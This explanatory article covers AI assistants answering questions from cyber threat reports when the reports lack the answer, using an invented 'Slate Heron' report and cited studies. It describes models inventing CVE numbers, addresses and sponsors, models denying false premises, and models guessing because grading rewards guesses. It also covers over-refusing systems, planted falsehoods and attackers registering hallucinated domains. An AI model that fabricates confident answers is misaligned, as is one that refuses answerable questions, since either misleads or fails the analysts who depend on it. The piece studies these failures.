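# Unanswerable Questions in AI Systems That Answer from Cyber Threat Reports

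## When does a threat report fail to answer a question?

Cyber threat intelligence (CTI) is collected and analysed information about attackers, their tools, methods and targets, which organisations use to decide how to defend their computers. Much of it comes as threat reports, which are written accounts of an attack, an attacker or a piece of malware. Security teams have more of these reports than they can read, so some now use a language model, a program that generates text from patterns learned in training, to answer questions from them. Often the reports do not contain the answer, and the model may then invent one and word it as confidently as an answer it found in the text.

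In this setting, a question is unanswerable if the reports the system may use do not contain enough information to answer it. A system abstains when it declines to answer such a question. If it gives an answer instead, that counts as a false answer, even if it happens to be right.

### Who writes threat reports, and who questions them

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016) sorts threat information into types. Indicators of compromise are technical traces of an attack, such as the address of a server the attacker controls or a file hash (a short fingerprint of a file's contents). Tactics, techniques and procedures describe how an attacker behaves. Security alerts are brief notices about current problems such as vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker can exploit. A threat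 report brings these types together in prose. Under the guide's definition, information becomes intelligence only once somebody has analysed or enriched it enough to support a decision.

Commercial security companies usually write the reports, as Lange, Müller and colleagues (2024) note in *AnnoCTR*. For *A Decade-long Landscape of Advanced Persistent Threats*, Yuldoshkhujaev, Jeon and colleagues (2025) collected 1,509 public reports from 2014 to 2023 on long, covert campaigns, typically the work of state-backed groups. Of these reports, 93.6% came from security companies such as Kaspersky, government agencies such as the FBI, or trusted news outlets. The rest came from individual experts and blogs.

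Incident responders, system administrators, heads of security and the analysts who brief them all read threat reports. In *CyberThreat-Eval*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe how analysts at a large technology company work. The analysts first sort incoming articles by subject and target, then search for further evidence on the incidents they accept, while drafting their own report with indicators, attack techniques, a timeline and countermeasures. One incident takes several hours. The questions are usually who attacked, by what route, which indicators to look for in one's own logs, and what to patch. Chen and colleagues criticize tests of language models for often making such questions multiple choice, when analysts almost never pick an attacker from a list. An analyst's question may also have no answer.

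### An invented report

The following report is invented, and so are the group, the malware and the victims in it.

> In March 2026 a group that we call Slate Heron broke into the networks of Harrow Freight, a shipping company, and Lindmoor, a hospital trust. In both networks the group installed Tindrop, a loader that fetches further malware from a remote server. Tindrop ran at Harrow Freight from 3 March until staff removed it on 17 March. We saw no ransomware in either network. The group has attacked transport companies since at least 2024.

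The report names the group, its loader and two victims, and notes that no ransomware, the malware that locks files and demands payment, was seen. It does not specify which vulnerability the group used to get in, which state sponsors it, or whether it stole data, though a security team would ask about all three early.

Real reports have the same sort of gaps. Yuldoshkhujaev and colleagues looked for ten items in each of their 1,509 reports and found all ten in exactly one. Seven of the items show how uneven the coverage is:

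| Item | Share of reports in which the researchers found it |
|---|---|
| Malware | 85.3% |
| Targeted sector | 81.4% |
| Initial attack route | 78.6% |
| Attacker | 72.2% |
| Victim country | 58.7% |
| Vulnerability, by its public CVE number | 27.6% |
| Duration of the attack | 15.6% |

The figures for attackers and attack routes are too low. A language model searched for both, and in a hand-checked sample of about 120 reports it found only 80% of the attackers and 77% of the routes. If it missed them at the same rate throughout, the true shares for both would be nearer 90%. The figure for vulnerabilities is more reliable, because CVE numbers have a fixed format and a simple pattern-matching tool caught 95% of them. A smaller collection shows a similar pattern. Das, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities*, turned 150 reports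 into graphs by hand and recorded 50 vulnerabilities in all, so at most a third of the reports can have named one.

A threat report may lack a CVE number because the attack involved no software flaw, as can happen when an attacker gets in with a deceptive email. Sometimes investigators never find out how the attacker got in. Beazley Security's *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026) states that 28% of ransomware cases in the third quarter began with an exploited external service, but this figure covers only cases "where initial access could be determined".

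### How a system answers from reports

Most systems that answer from a collection of documents use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches passages from the documents and a language model writes an answer from them. *Beyond RAG for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Hamzić, Skopik and colleagues, 2026) compares four retrieval designs, including a plain version of RAG. In that version, software cuts each report into 200-character passages, each overlapping the next by 20 characters. An embedding model converts each passage into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a question arrives, the embedding model converts it too, and the system picks the three passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. The language model then writes an answer using the question, the three passages and some standing instructions.

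The model sees only those three passages from the collection, and the system cuts reports into passages mechanically. If it cuts every 200 characters, the Slate Heron report becomes three passages, and the first cut falls in the middle of the second sentence. The passage containing the sentence about ransomware then mentions neither Slate Heron nor Lindmoor. To answer whether Slate Heron used ransomware at Lindmoor, the system must still pick that passage from a collection that may hold thousands about ransomware.

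The model also draws on what it learned in training, which researchers call parametric knowledge, so it can produce an answer even when the passages don't contain one.

### Absent facts and near misses

*Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention research by Wen, Yao and colleagues, defines abstention broadly as any refusal to answer, including refusal of a harmful request. It also counts partial cases, in which a model disclaims knowledge and then guesses. *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, by Peng, Choubey and colleagues (2024), likewise includes dangerous requests among its six kinds of unanswerable request, along with gibberish, requests for a photograph from a text-only system, and questions too vague to answer. For threat reports, the useful sense of abstention is the narrower one, in which the system declines because the evidence is insufficient. A request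 for working malware may call for refusal even when the reports contain all the code.

The simplest case of insufficient evidence is a report that leaves out the fact a question asks for. "Which vulnerability did Slate Heron exploit at Harrow Freight?" has no answer in the invented report, although the report covers the group, the victim and the break-in. This is a near-miss question because the text discusses its subject but doesn't contain the answer. A question about the weather in Oslo would also be unanswerable, but no retrieved passage would look relevant to it.

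Researchers encountered near misses in reading comprehension tests well before people asked language models about malware. The Stanford Question Answering Dataset, SQuAD, tests whether a program can find the answer to a question in a paragraph. In the first version, every question could be answered from its paragraph, so a program could do well by choosing the phrase that seemed most related, without checking that the text supported it. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) therefore introduced SQuAD 2.0, which added 53,775 questions that the paragraphs could not answer. Paid crowdworkers wrote these questions. Each had to concern the paragraph's subject, and the paragraph had to contain something of the right type to be mistaken for an answer. For example, one question is what a 1937 treaty on whaling was called. The paragraph mentions the treaty without naming it,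 but it does name the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940, which a program could wrongly choose.

A strong system of the time scored 86 out of 100 on the old test but 66 on the new one, which gave credit for correct abstention. People scored 89.5 on the new test. When systems wrongly answered an unanswerable question, about half of their answers exactly matched the plausible phrase the crowdworker had marked. The systems were much better at spotting unanswerable questions that Rajpurkar and colleagues had generated with software, for instance by pairing a question with another paragraph from the same article. Rajpurkar and colleagues also checked 100 of the new test's "unanswerable" questions by hand and found that 7 had an answer.

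According to *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026), later test sets sorted unanswerable questions by type, including false premises, outdated information and unclear intent. Hamzić and colleagues followed the SQuAD 2.0 pattern when they wrote unanswerable questions about threat reports.

### Silence and stated negatives

The Lindmoor report answers the question "Did Slate Heron use ransomware?" because its authors state that they saw none. It does not mention data theft, so it leaves "Did Slate Heron steal data?" unanswered. If a system replies "no" to both questions, the report supports only the first reply.

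People also answer yes-or-no questions that the text doesn't settle. *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?* (2021) describes a re-examination of questions from two established datasets, all of which had already been labeled "yes" or "no". The new annotators judged 9% of the questions in one dataset and 13% in the other to be unanswerable, in some cases because the passage didn't cover the topic. For example, one question asked whether American Nintendo 64 games work in Australia, but the passage never mentioned Australia. That omission might hint that the answer is "no", but a reader can't tell from the passage.

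The absence of something from a list shows that it didn't happen only if the list is complete. The invented report names two victims, but it covers only the cases its authors knew about, so it doesn't establish that Slate Heron attacked no banks in March 2026. The statement "We saw no ransomware" is also limited to what the authors saw, so a careful answer says that they saw none, rather than that there was none.

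### False premises, and premises nobody can check

The question "Which ransomware did Slate Heron use at Lindmoor?" rests on a premise that the report contradicts. Peng and colleagues class such questions as unanswerable. *CREPE* (2022) argues that they can be answered by correcting the premise, and reports that 25% of questions in online forums have a false premise. For the Lindmoor question, the second view seems better, since the report contains the correction the questioner needs.

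The question "Which state sponsors Slate Heron?" assumes that some state does, which the report neither confirms nor contradicts. The vulnerability question similarly assumes that the group exploited a vulnerability, when it may have got in by email. In *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* (2021), two researchers examined 100 unanswerable questions from a standard question-answering dataset and agreed that 30 were unanswerable because they relied on a premise that could not be verified from the document.

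A system can fail here by inventing a sponsor or by declaring that there is none. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, call the second failure premise denial and show it with questions about the video game Minecraft. They gave models wiki pages from before April 2025 and asked about items added later. One question was how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The correct answer is 4, but the pages listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond versions. Gemma 4 31B replied that the context did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B replied that no such item existed and that it would therefore provide 0 points. Llama 3.3 70B, working without the pages, answered 8. As Thakur and colleagues point out, absence from the available sources does not show that a thing does not exist. Similarly, a loader first named last week will be missing from last month's threat reports.

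### Answers that the reader must infer

A report can answer a question without stating the answer. No sentence gives the length of time Tindrop ran at Harrow Freight, but the dates show that it was fourteen days. Likewise, Slate Heron attacked Lindmoor, a hospital trust, so it attacked a healthcare organisation. A system that declines such questions because the words are not in the text is too cautious.

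Much of what analysts want from reports is implied rather than stated. Lange and colleagues had a specialist mark every attack technique in 120 reports, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of them. The specialist found 1,098 explicit mentions and 2,292 implicit ones, where the reader has to recognise the technique from a description. For example, downloading further malware, as Tindrop does, counts as "Ingress Tool Transfer" in the catalogue, whether or not the report uses that phrase.

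The line between inference and guesswork is not sharp, however. When a second professional marked nine of the reports, the two annotators' lists of techniques matched only moderately, with an average score of 54 out of 100. The second annotator had little training in the scheme, so that figure probably understates how well experts can agree. Still, a question can be answerable for one competent reader and not for another. But no reader could infer the name of a sponsoring state from a shipping company and a hospital.

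### Conflicting reports and missed passages

The remaining cases arise only with a collection of reports. Suppose a second company reports on the break-in at Harrow Freight and blames a group it calls Umber Fox. The two reports may contradict each other, or the two companies may use different names for the same group. For example, some companies call APT28 Fancy Bear, Pawn Storm or Sofacy. Yuldoshkhujaev and colleagues merged three lists of attackers, totaling 1,684 entries, and found 800 duplicates. They warn that errors may remain because no authority settles the names. Wen and colleagues list conflicting evidence as one reason to abstain from answering. The collection still supports a limited answer, which is that one company blames Slate Heron and another blames Umber Fox.

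In the last case, the collection contains the answer but the system fails to retrieve it. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) examined 800 supposedly unanswerable questions in six languages and found that some had answers on the web, but the dataset had paired them with the wrong article. RAG systems repeat this error on a smaller scale. For Thakur and colleagues' 700 answerable questions, the standard search returned the passage with the answer among its top five results 91% of the time, so the model never saw that passage in the other 9%. The model can't distinguish a missed passage from an absent fact, so declining is sensible in both cases. The difference matters to the analyst, because a second search would find a missed passage, but no search of the same reports would find an absent fact.

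### Supported, true and useful

Whether a report supports an answer is separate from whether the answer is true. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) test whether a passage P supports a statement s by asking if an ordinary reader would agree that "According to P, s". They deliberately leave out whether P is right or trustworthy.

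If staff at Harrow Freight later discover that a second copy of Tindrop ran until 25 March, the answer "it ran until 17 March" passes the test but is false. Suppose instead that Slate Heron did get in through a flaw in remote-access software, and that the model learned this from a news article in its training data. Its answer is then true, but nothing in the report supports it, and an analyst cannot tell it from an invention. A citation does not solve this problem. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) notes that a wrong answer may carry a correct citation. The model also may not have got its answer from the passage it cites.

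Researchers disagree about whether a model may answer from memory. Thakur and colleagues allow it, and call a question unanswerable only if neither the documents nor the model's knowledge is enough to answer it. Many other tests require the model to use only the supplied documents. This stricter rule suits threat intelligence better, because a team planning to block an address or take a server offline needs to see where the claim came from. However, it sometimes suppresses a correct answer.

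An answer can be supported and true without being useful. For example, "Slate Heron used malware" does not help an administrator decide what to patch tonight. "The report does not identify how the attackers got in" is more useful, because the administrator at least knows to check other reports or the company's own logs.

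## What goes wrong when a security team acts on an invented answer?

A false answer does harm when it changes a decision. Suppose a retailer finds Tindrop on one of its servers. Its security team asks an assistant four questions that the Slate Heron report does not answer, and the assistant invents an answer to each. The questions are which vulnerability the group exploits, which server Tindrop contacts, which government sponsors the group, and whether the group steals data.

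### The wrong patch and the wrong block

For the vulnerability, the assistant gives the CVE number of a flaw in a remote-access product. The flaw is real, so an administrator who looks up the number finds a serious problem and a patch for it. The public entry doesn't connect the flaw to Slate Heron, but the lookup feels like confirmation. The administrator patches remote access tonight and leaves the file-transfer server, which the attackers used, until next week. The result may be worse if the retailer doesn't run the named product, because the team may conclude that it was never exposed and stop looking for the way in.

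The analyst who asked the question can catch this mistake most easily, by searching the report for the CVE number before passing it on. The administrator probably sees only a request to patch. Once the patch is in place, nothing looks wrong until the attackers come back by the same route. Analysts will often face this problem, since most threat reports give no CVE number.

Blocking an invented server address can do two kinds of damage at once. If the address belongs to a harmless service, such as a payment company, the block stops the shops from taking cards, while Tindrop's real server stays reachable. Staff will complain about the failed payments within minutes, and somebody will trace the fault to the new block, but the malware traffic that still gets through will prompt no complaints. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with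 25 people from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. Participants warned of both missed threats and interruptions to legitimate business. One had seen a milder version, in which a model kept flagging the company's nightly backups as possible data theft because it had no information about the backup schedule.

A made-up file hash is harder to notice. A common type of hash has 64 hexadecimal characters, which allows about 10^77 values, so a random one will match no file on any computer. A team that searches its machines for the hash will find nothing, and may take that as evidence that the malware is gone.

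Before approving a block on an address, an analyst can check who owns it and which of the company's systems use it. Ceraku's *RAG-H* proposes a question-answering system for security operations centres that can log a summary automatically, but always needs an analyst's approval and a minimum level of evidence to block an address or isolate a machine. This approval is of little use if the analyst sees only the assistant's answer and not the report's own wording.

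### The wrong attacker and the closed investigation

If the assistant invents a state sponsor for an attack, the team may look for slow, quiet theft of documents while a criminal group prepares to encrypt the tills. Management may also tell customers, the police or a regulator that a foreign government attacked the company. A public accusation is harder to take back than a mistaken block, which an administrator can lift in a minute.

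The lawyers and press officers who check a public statement based on an invented answer are unlikely to know the original threat report, so the head of threat intelligence has to see the draft before it goes out. Once the statement is published, the first person to spot the error may be someone at the security company that wrote the report.

Models are also weak at describing attackers. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 studies and singles out the test by Chen and colleagues, which follows analysts' real work. No model in that test described complex attackers well enough for analysts to accept the result. Newer models may do better, but the Slate Heron report would still contain nothing about a sponsor.

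The assistant answers the question about data theft by saying that Slate Heron does not steal data. The team then removes Tindrop and closes the case. The report never mentions theft, and even if it clearly stated that Harrow Freight lost no data, that would not establish what happened on the retailer's network. The lead investigator could catch the mistake by asking which of the retailer's own logs show that no data left.

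The retailer has limited time to answer that question because evidence disappears after an attack. *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (Sleeba and Nath, 2026) describes how organisations routinely overwrite old logs to save space, and how the contents of a computer's memory last only while the machine is running. The paper is about police officers, but a company's own investigators lose evidence in the same ways. If the retailer learns of the theft months later, when its customers' details appear for sale, it may no longer have the records that show what the attackers copied.

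These four routes are inferences from how security teams work, and the evidence for them includes no documented case of a CTI assistant's false answer causing harm. Such a case would be hard to recognise from outside, because the company would probably blame a poor patching decision or an analyst's mistake. More than twenty of the studies that Palmieri and colleagues reviewed name invented output as a concern, but the reviewers found an overall rate of it for only one system built for open-source intelligence, which is intelligence from public sources.

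### How one error becomes two sources

Suppose the analyst copies the invented CVE number into the incident ticket without mentioning the assistant. The assistant searches old tickets as well as threat reports. A month later a colleague asks how Slate Heron breaks in, and the assistant retrieves the ticket and cites it. The new answer passes the attribution test of Rashkin and colleagues because the cited passage supports it. The colleague now seems to have two sources, the assistant and an internal record, but both repeat the same invented number.

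If the retailer shares its findings with other companies, one of them may repeat the invented CVE number in its own report. The retailer's team then reads that report and mistakes it for independent confirmation.

A detection rule based on an invented answer can even produce false evidence for that answer. Suppose an engineer writes a rule that raises an alert whenever a computer contacts the invented server address, but the address belongs to a popular file-sharing service. Each time an employee shares a file through the service, the rule records contact with a Slate Heron server. After a week, the team has dozens of false sightings.

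Some teams already use models to write the kinds of text that could introduce an error. One engineer told Thurner and colleagues that their centre now uses a model to write text for incident reports. Another had used one to draft detection rules and found that it mixed up details of the products. Ceraku describes how falsehoods that an attacker plants can spread in a similar way, from the assistant's answer into incident reports and then into playbooks, which are scripts for responding to an attack.

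Agreement between documents is weak protection against this kind of error. Ceraku's system gives a document more credibility when other documents in the collection share its indicators or make the same claims. That helps against a single forged document, but several internal tickets that repeat one mistake could make each other look credible. The analyst who writes the first ticket can prevent this by recording the report and sentence that support the claim, or noting that none does. Otherwise, later readers have to trace every copy back to its origin.

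### Why a specific answer is hard to doubt

When a colleague writes down a CVE number, the number is some evidence that they looked it up, because people seldom make up such details at work. A language model can produce an exact number as easily as a vague phrase, so an exact answer is no longer evidence that anyone checked. A quick look at the report doesn't help much with a near-miss question. The reader finds the group, victim and malware just as the assistant described them, and may not notice that the one new detail is missing.

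The interviews by Thurner and colleagues suggest that practitioners are least wary of using models for reading. Almost all participants found them helpful for summarising threat intelligence, while a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detecting attacks and analysing incidents. But those decisions rest partly on what the team has read, so a CVE number invented in a summary can still reach the patching schedule.

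People also turn to a model when they are least able to check it. One participant gave a model the manual for an unfamiliar wireless controller and asked it to process the controller's log. Another was pleased that junior analysts could now ask a searchable assistant their questions, leaving senior colleagues free for other work. This saves time, but it also removes a chance for a senior colleague to catch a false answer. Participants worried about relying too much on models. Thurner and colleagues found that as participants hand over more work, their concern shifts from false alarms to missed attacks.

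These are the perceptions of volunteers who already used language models and may have overstated how carefully they check the output. To learn how often analysts accept invented answers, researchers would have to give them a mix of true and false answers and count the false ones they accept.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an earlier study of written summaries, with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries that the model wrote alone often left out critical details or introduced errors. When analysts and the model worked together, the job took less effort and the summaries were more readable and consistent. But a readable summary can still be wrong, and readers have less reason to check a well-written summary against its source. Omissions also affect later questions. If a summary leaves out the date Tindrop first ran, a system that searches only summaries cannot work out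 how long Tindrop ran.

### The report about the Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military falsely stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The case concerns military intelligence, not CTI, but the error spread in much the same way.

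Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarises CNN's report. An analyst at Special Operations Command questioned a chatbot using intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made it look like any other. Officials discovered the mistake when they examined the underlying intelligence, while aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship.

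CNN relied on four unnamed people, two of whom described the preparations for boarding. One of the four said the episode "almost started a war". The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's questions, and CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. It is also unclear from Schuler's summary whether the chatbot filled a gap in the intelligence or misread what was there. The case is therefore better evidence of how people come to trust a false answer than of why a model produces one. The check also came late, since someone could have compared the claim with the underlying intelligence before the report went out.

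### Invented domains that attackers register

Attackers can also exploit a false answer directly. Suppose the retailer's analyst asks where to download a removal tool for Tindrop. The report gives no link, so the assistant makes up a plausible web address. The link won't work if nobody owns the domain, but if an attacker has registered it, the analyst may download malware.

*Phantom Squatting* (June 2026) examines how often models invent such addresses. It comes from Unit 42, the threat research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The researchers gave 685,339 prompts about 913 brands to two small, inexpensive models from 2025 and collected 2.1 million different addresses. About 37% of these did not exist, and threat intelligence systems already listed another 0.6% as malicious. The researchers then watched to see whether anyone registered the invented domains.

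On 8 March 2026 the models produced addresses at a domain that resembled a national postal service's online marketplace. On 31 March somebody registered the domain and set up a fake shop to collect payment details and identity documents. In another case, somebody registered the domain 51 days after the models produced it, and the new site offered a malicious Android app in the name of a postal service. Filters that rely on a domain's reputation tend to miss such sites because a newly registered domain has no history. An analyst who looks up the address before clicking may find nothing against it.

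The researchers wrote prompts that exploited known weaknesses, such as a model's tendency to accept a premise, and discarded every response in which the model gave no address or admitted that it didn't know, so the 37% is not a false-answer rate. They also estimate that about 250,000 of the invented domains were still free to register, which is hard to reconcile with their own breakdown, in which only about 87,630 addresses had a wholly unregistered domain.

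It is also uncertain whether the attackers got the names from a model. Unit 42 argues that attackers are actively exploiting these invented names, but in one of its own examples, a criminal registered a domain imitating a bank in the United Arab Emirates 11 months before Unit 42's models came up with the same name. The criminal may have thought of it independently, since a brand followed by "business" or "login" is an obvious choice for a person too. In the marketplace case, the files that Unit 42 recovered show that the attacker built the fake shop with an AI coding assistant, but not where the domain name came from. Either way, the link is equally dangerous to an analyst who follows it.

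Attackers could exploit invented answers. Kovacs (2026), in *‘HalluSquatting’ Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism*, reports that researchers used names invented by popular AI assistants to run code remotely, in a demonstration without real victims.

### When no answer costs more

A system that declines to answer can also do harm. Some attackers now steal data less than an hour after first gaining access, according to Unit 42, so a team that waits for certainty about Tindrop's server may block it too late. Sleeba and Nath warn that teams can permanently lose evidence if they hesitate in the first minutes.

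One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that acting late was a greater risk than acting on a model's mistake. "If an account is accidentally locked, it's not a big deal," the analyst said, because an administrator can unlock it the next day. Another analyst thought automated responses were too risky. The heads of security in the study called automation essential because of the number of alerts. One already used a language model to help sort alerts about accounts that log in from two distant places within an impossibly short time.

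The disagreement is partly about which action people have in mind. If a team wrongly locks an account, the owner notices at once and the fix is easy. If it closes an investigation too early, nobody may notice until the logs are gone. A guess can be worth acting on when deciding whether to lock an account but not when deciding whether to close an investigation, and a threshold for answering can reflect that. Many urgent steps don't depend on the missing fact. The retailer can disconnect the infected server without knowing who sponsors Slate Heron, although it can't block Tindrop's server without the address.

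A system that often declines to answer may also lead analysts to stop using it. In Ceraku's experiment, the hardened system scored lower than an ordinary one even on documents with no planted falsehoods, because it declined when the evidence looked weak and the scoring counted each refusal as an error. Ceraku regards these refusals as safer behaviour, but an analyst who knows the answer is in the collection may think the tool doesn't work.

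The evidence that people abandon such tools is indirect. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites research in which concerns about trust and transparency held back the use of AI in security work. Ceraku cites studies in which unreliable output reduced analysts' trust, and analysts rejected help when they could not see why the system had picked a piece of evidence. These findings concern tools that answer badly or opaquely. It is a reasonable guess, but only a guess, that analysts will also distrust or reject a tool that declines too often. If they do, some will take their questions to a public chatbot without access to the company's reports, which will make every question about Slate Heron unanswerable.

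## Why do language models answer when the report is silent?

A language model writes by picking likely next words, and a CVE number is likely to follow a question that asks for one. Further training can make "the report does not name one" the more likely reply. Several causes work against that, and most of the evidence about them comes from general-knowledge questions and maths problems. Retrieval is the exception, because Hamzić and colleagues tested different retrieval designs with unanswerable questions about threat reports. Applying the findings on the other causes to threat reports is an inference.

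### Grading that rewards a guess

Many exams give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a student who doesn't know the answer does best to guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that developers grade language models by the same rule, so the models guess too.

Suppose a test asks which vulnerability Slate Heron exploited at Harrow Freight. The examiners know the answer, but the model's best candidate has only a 10% chance of being right. What the guess is worth depends on the grading:

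| Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" | Expected score of the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 1 | −3 | 0 | −2.6 |

Under the first rule the guess beats "I don't know", and it would still do so with a 1% chance of being right. The other two rows follow a proposal by Kalai and colleagues, in which the test states a confidence threshold t and deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A deduction of 1 point corresponds to a threshold of 50%, and a deduction of 3 points to 75%. (The paper prints 2 points for 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

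Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at most. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing useful.

The argument concerns questions that have an answer. The Slate Heron report names no vulnerability, so a test based on it could give the point for abstaining, as SQuAD 2.0 does. But a model whose training has mostly rewarded answers will probably give one here too.

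The proof is about the best way to take a test, and doesn't by itself show that training makes models guess. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models on maths problems by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one earned 0, and an abstention earned a credit that the researchers varied. On problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition, the error rate was 79.1% when abstaining earned nothing and 8.9% when it earned 0.8 points, while the share of problems solved fell by only 3.1 percentage points. Each prompt also told the model how cautious to be, so the reward was not the only influence on its behaviour. The problems also all had solutions, so the model was abstaining because they were too hard, not because information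 was missing.

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. Abstention got worse after the last stage, which rewarded answers that software could verify as correct. But on questions that lack necessary context, the closest match to questions a threat report doesn't answer, abstention fell sharply at an earlier stage, when the model was learning to imitate sample answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that few of the sample questions lacked context. If so, rewards for guessing are only part of the problem, and the model also had too few good abstentions to imitate.

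### Memory of better-known attackers

The other half of Kalai and colleagues' paper concerns what a model learns from text before anybody grades its answers. A model can learn the spelling of plurals from a pattern, but it can only memorise facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. The paper proves that for such facts, a model's error rate is at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong. This is because, when many facts appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all.

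The bound applies only to a model that has completed just this first stage of training, and only if its probabilities match the text it learned from. It does not make false answers inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never invent anything if it took answers from a fixed list, used a calculator for arithmetic, and returned "I don't know" for everything else.

A model cannot infer the CVE number of the vulnerability a group exploited from a name like "Slate Heron", just as it cannot infer a person's birthday from their name. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. But large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears so often in the training text.

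Models also know more about famous attackers than obscure ones. Suppose the report had described APT28 instead of Slate Heron, and had again left out the sponsor. A model trained on years of reports about APT28 can answer "Russian military intelligence", which several Western governments have publicly named as the sponsor. The answer is probably true, but the report doesn't support it. If the analyst asks which malware the group installed and the report doesn't specify, the model may name a tool from an earlier campaign. That answer is more likely to be wrong, because groups change their tools more often than their sponsors. The model has no history to draw on for a new group such as Slate Heron, but it may answer with details about a better-known group that also attacks shipping companies.

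Asking a model the same question several times can expose an invented birthday, because the dates differ, but a remembered answer may be the same every time. In *Anchored Confabulation*, Lathkar (2026) reports that when the retrieved passages were inadequate and the model was free to use its memory, three attempts at an answer agreed almost perfectly, scoring about 0.976 out of 1. If a model gives an analyst the same answer three times about who sponsors APT28, that agreement therefore doesn't show that the report names a sponsor.

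A direct test of this cause would give a model the same report twice, once with a famous group's name and once with an invented one, and ask a question the report doesn't answer. None of these experiments did that, so the size of the effect in threat intelligence is unknown.

### Passages that look like an answer

Plain RAG gives the model the three closest passages even if no passage in the collection contains the answer. For the question about Harrow Freight, the system might fetch the opening of the Slate Heron report and a passage from another report. That second passage describes a different group that broke into a different shipping company through a flaw with a CVE number. Because the CVE number appears next to text about a shipping company, the model may attach it to Slate Heron.

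In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) measured how search affects whether models abstain from answering. They assembled 1,188 general questions, half of them unanswerable, and matched the two halves for length and subject. The unanswerable questions concerned unknown facts ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), rested on a false premise or left out essential information. The researchers tested nine models on the questions, with and without the ability to search Wikipedia up to ten times.

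With search, the models' average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, while their average abstention rate on unanswerable questions fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. The paper reports these as relative changes, a gain of 24.0% and a loss of 12.8%. Much of the loss comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight lost about 2.5 percentage points on average, and one of them improved slightly. A language model graded the answers and agreed with human graders 84% of the time, so a difference of 2.5 points is weak evidence of a real decline. Search seems to have helped a great deal with answerable questions but not to have helped models abstain.

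The content of the retrieved documents mattered much more than whether the models used search. Xie and colleagues sorted the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions by whether they seemed to support an answer or indicated that there was none. When all the documents seemed to support an answer, six models abstained on only 16% to 20% of the questions. When all of them indicated that there was no answer, the models abstained on 89% to 99%. The researchers did not assign documents to questions at random, so easier questions may explain some of this gap. When they added ten invented documents per question to the collection, each indicating that there was no answer, abstention rose by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the search ranked those documents too low.

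Documents that mention missing information are also rare. They made up only 13% to 22% of the search results for unanswerable questions, since people mostly write down what they know. Threat reports probably have the same bias. The Slate Heron report states that its authors saw no ransomware, but it has no similar statement about how the group got in. If it had said "we could not determine the initial access route", the system could have retrieved that sentence and answered the analyst directly.

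Passages that almost answer a question may do more harm than irrelevant text. When Xie and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with a noisy collection of web pages, the models abstained about as often as before (50.1% against 50.2%). With live web search, which returned a mixture of relevant and misleading pages, abstention fell to 46.5%. Xie and colleagues suggest that consistently poor results may make it easier for a model to tell that a question has no answer.

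As the researchers let the model o4-mini search more, up to 19 times, its accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving at about seven searches, while its abstention kept getting worse. Some threat-intelligence systems query a knowledge graph and rewrite the query when it returns no results, which gives them more chances to find something that resembles an answer.

Earlier turns in a conversation can also make a model more likely to answer. Xie and colleagues put the same final question to GPT-4o-mini after up to nine turns of conversation. The model abstained less often as the conversation grew longer if the earlier questions had answers, but its abstention rate held steady if they did not. An analyst usually starts with what the report covers, such as who attacked whom and with what malware, so the question about the vulnerability comes after a run of answered questions.

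### When part of the answer is there

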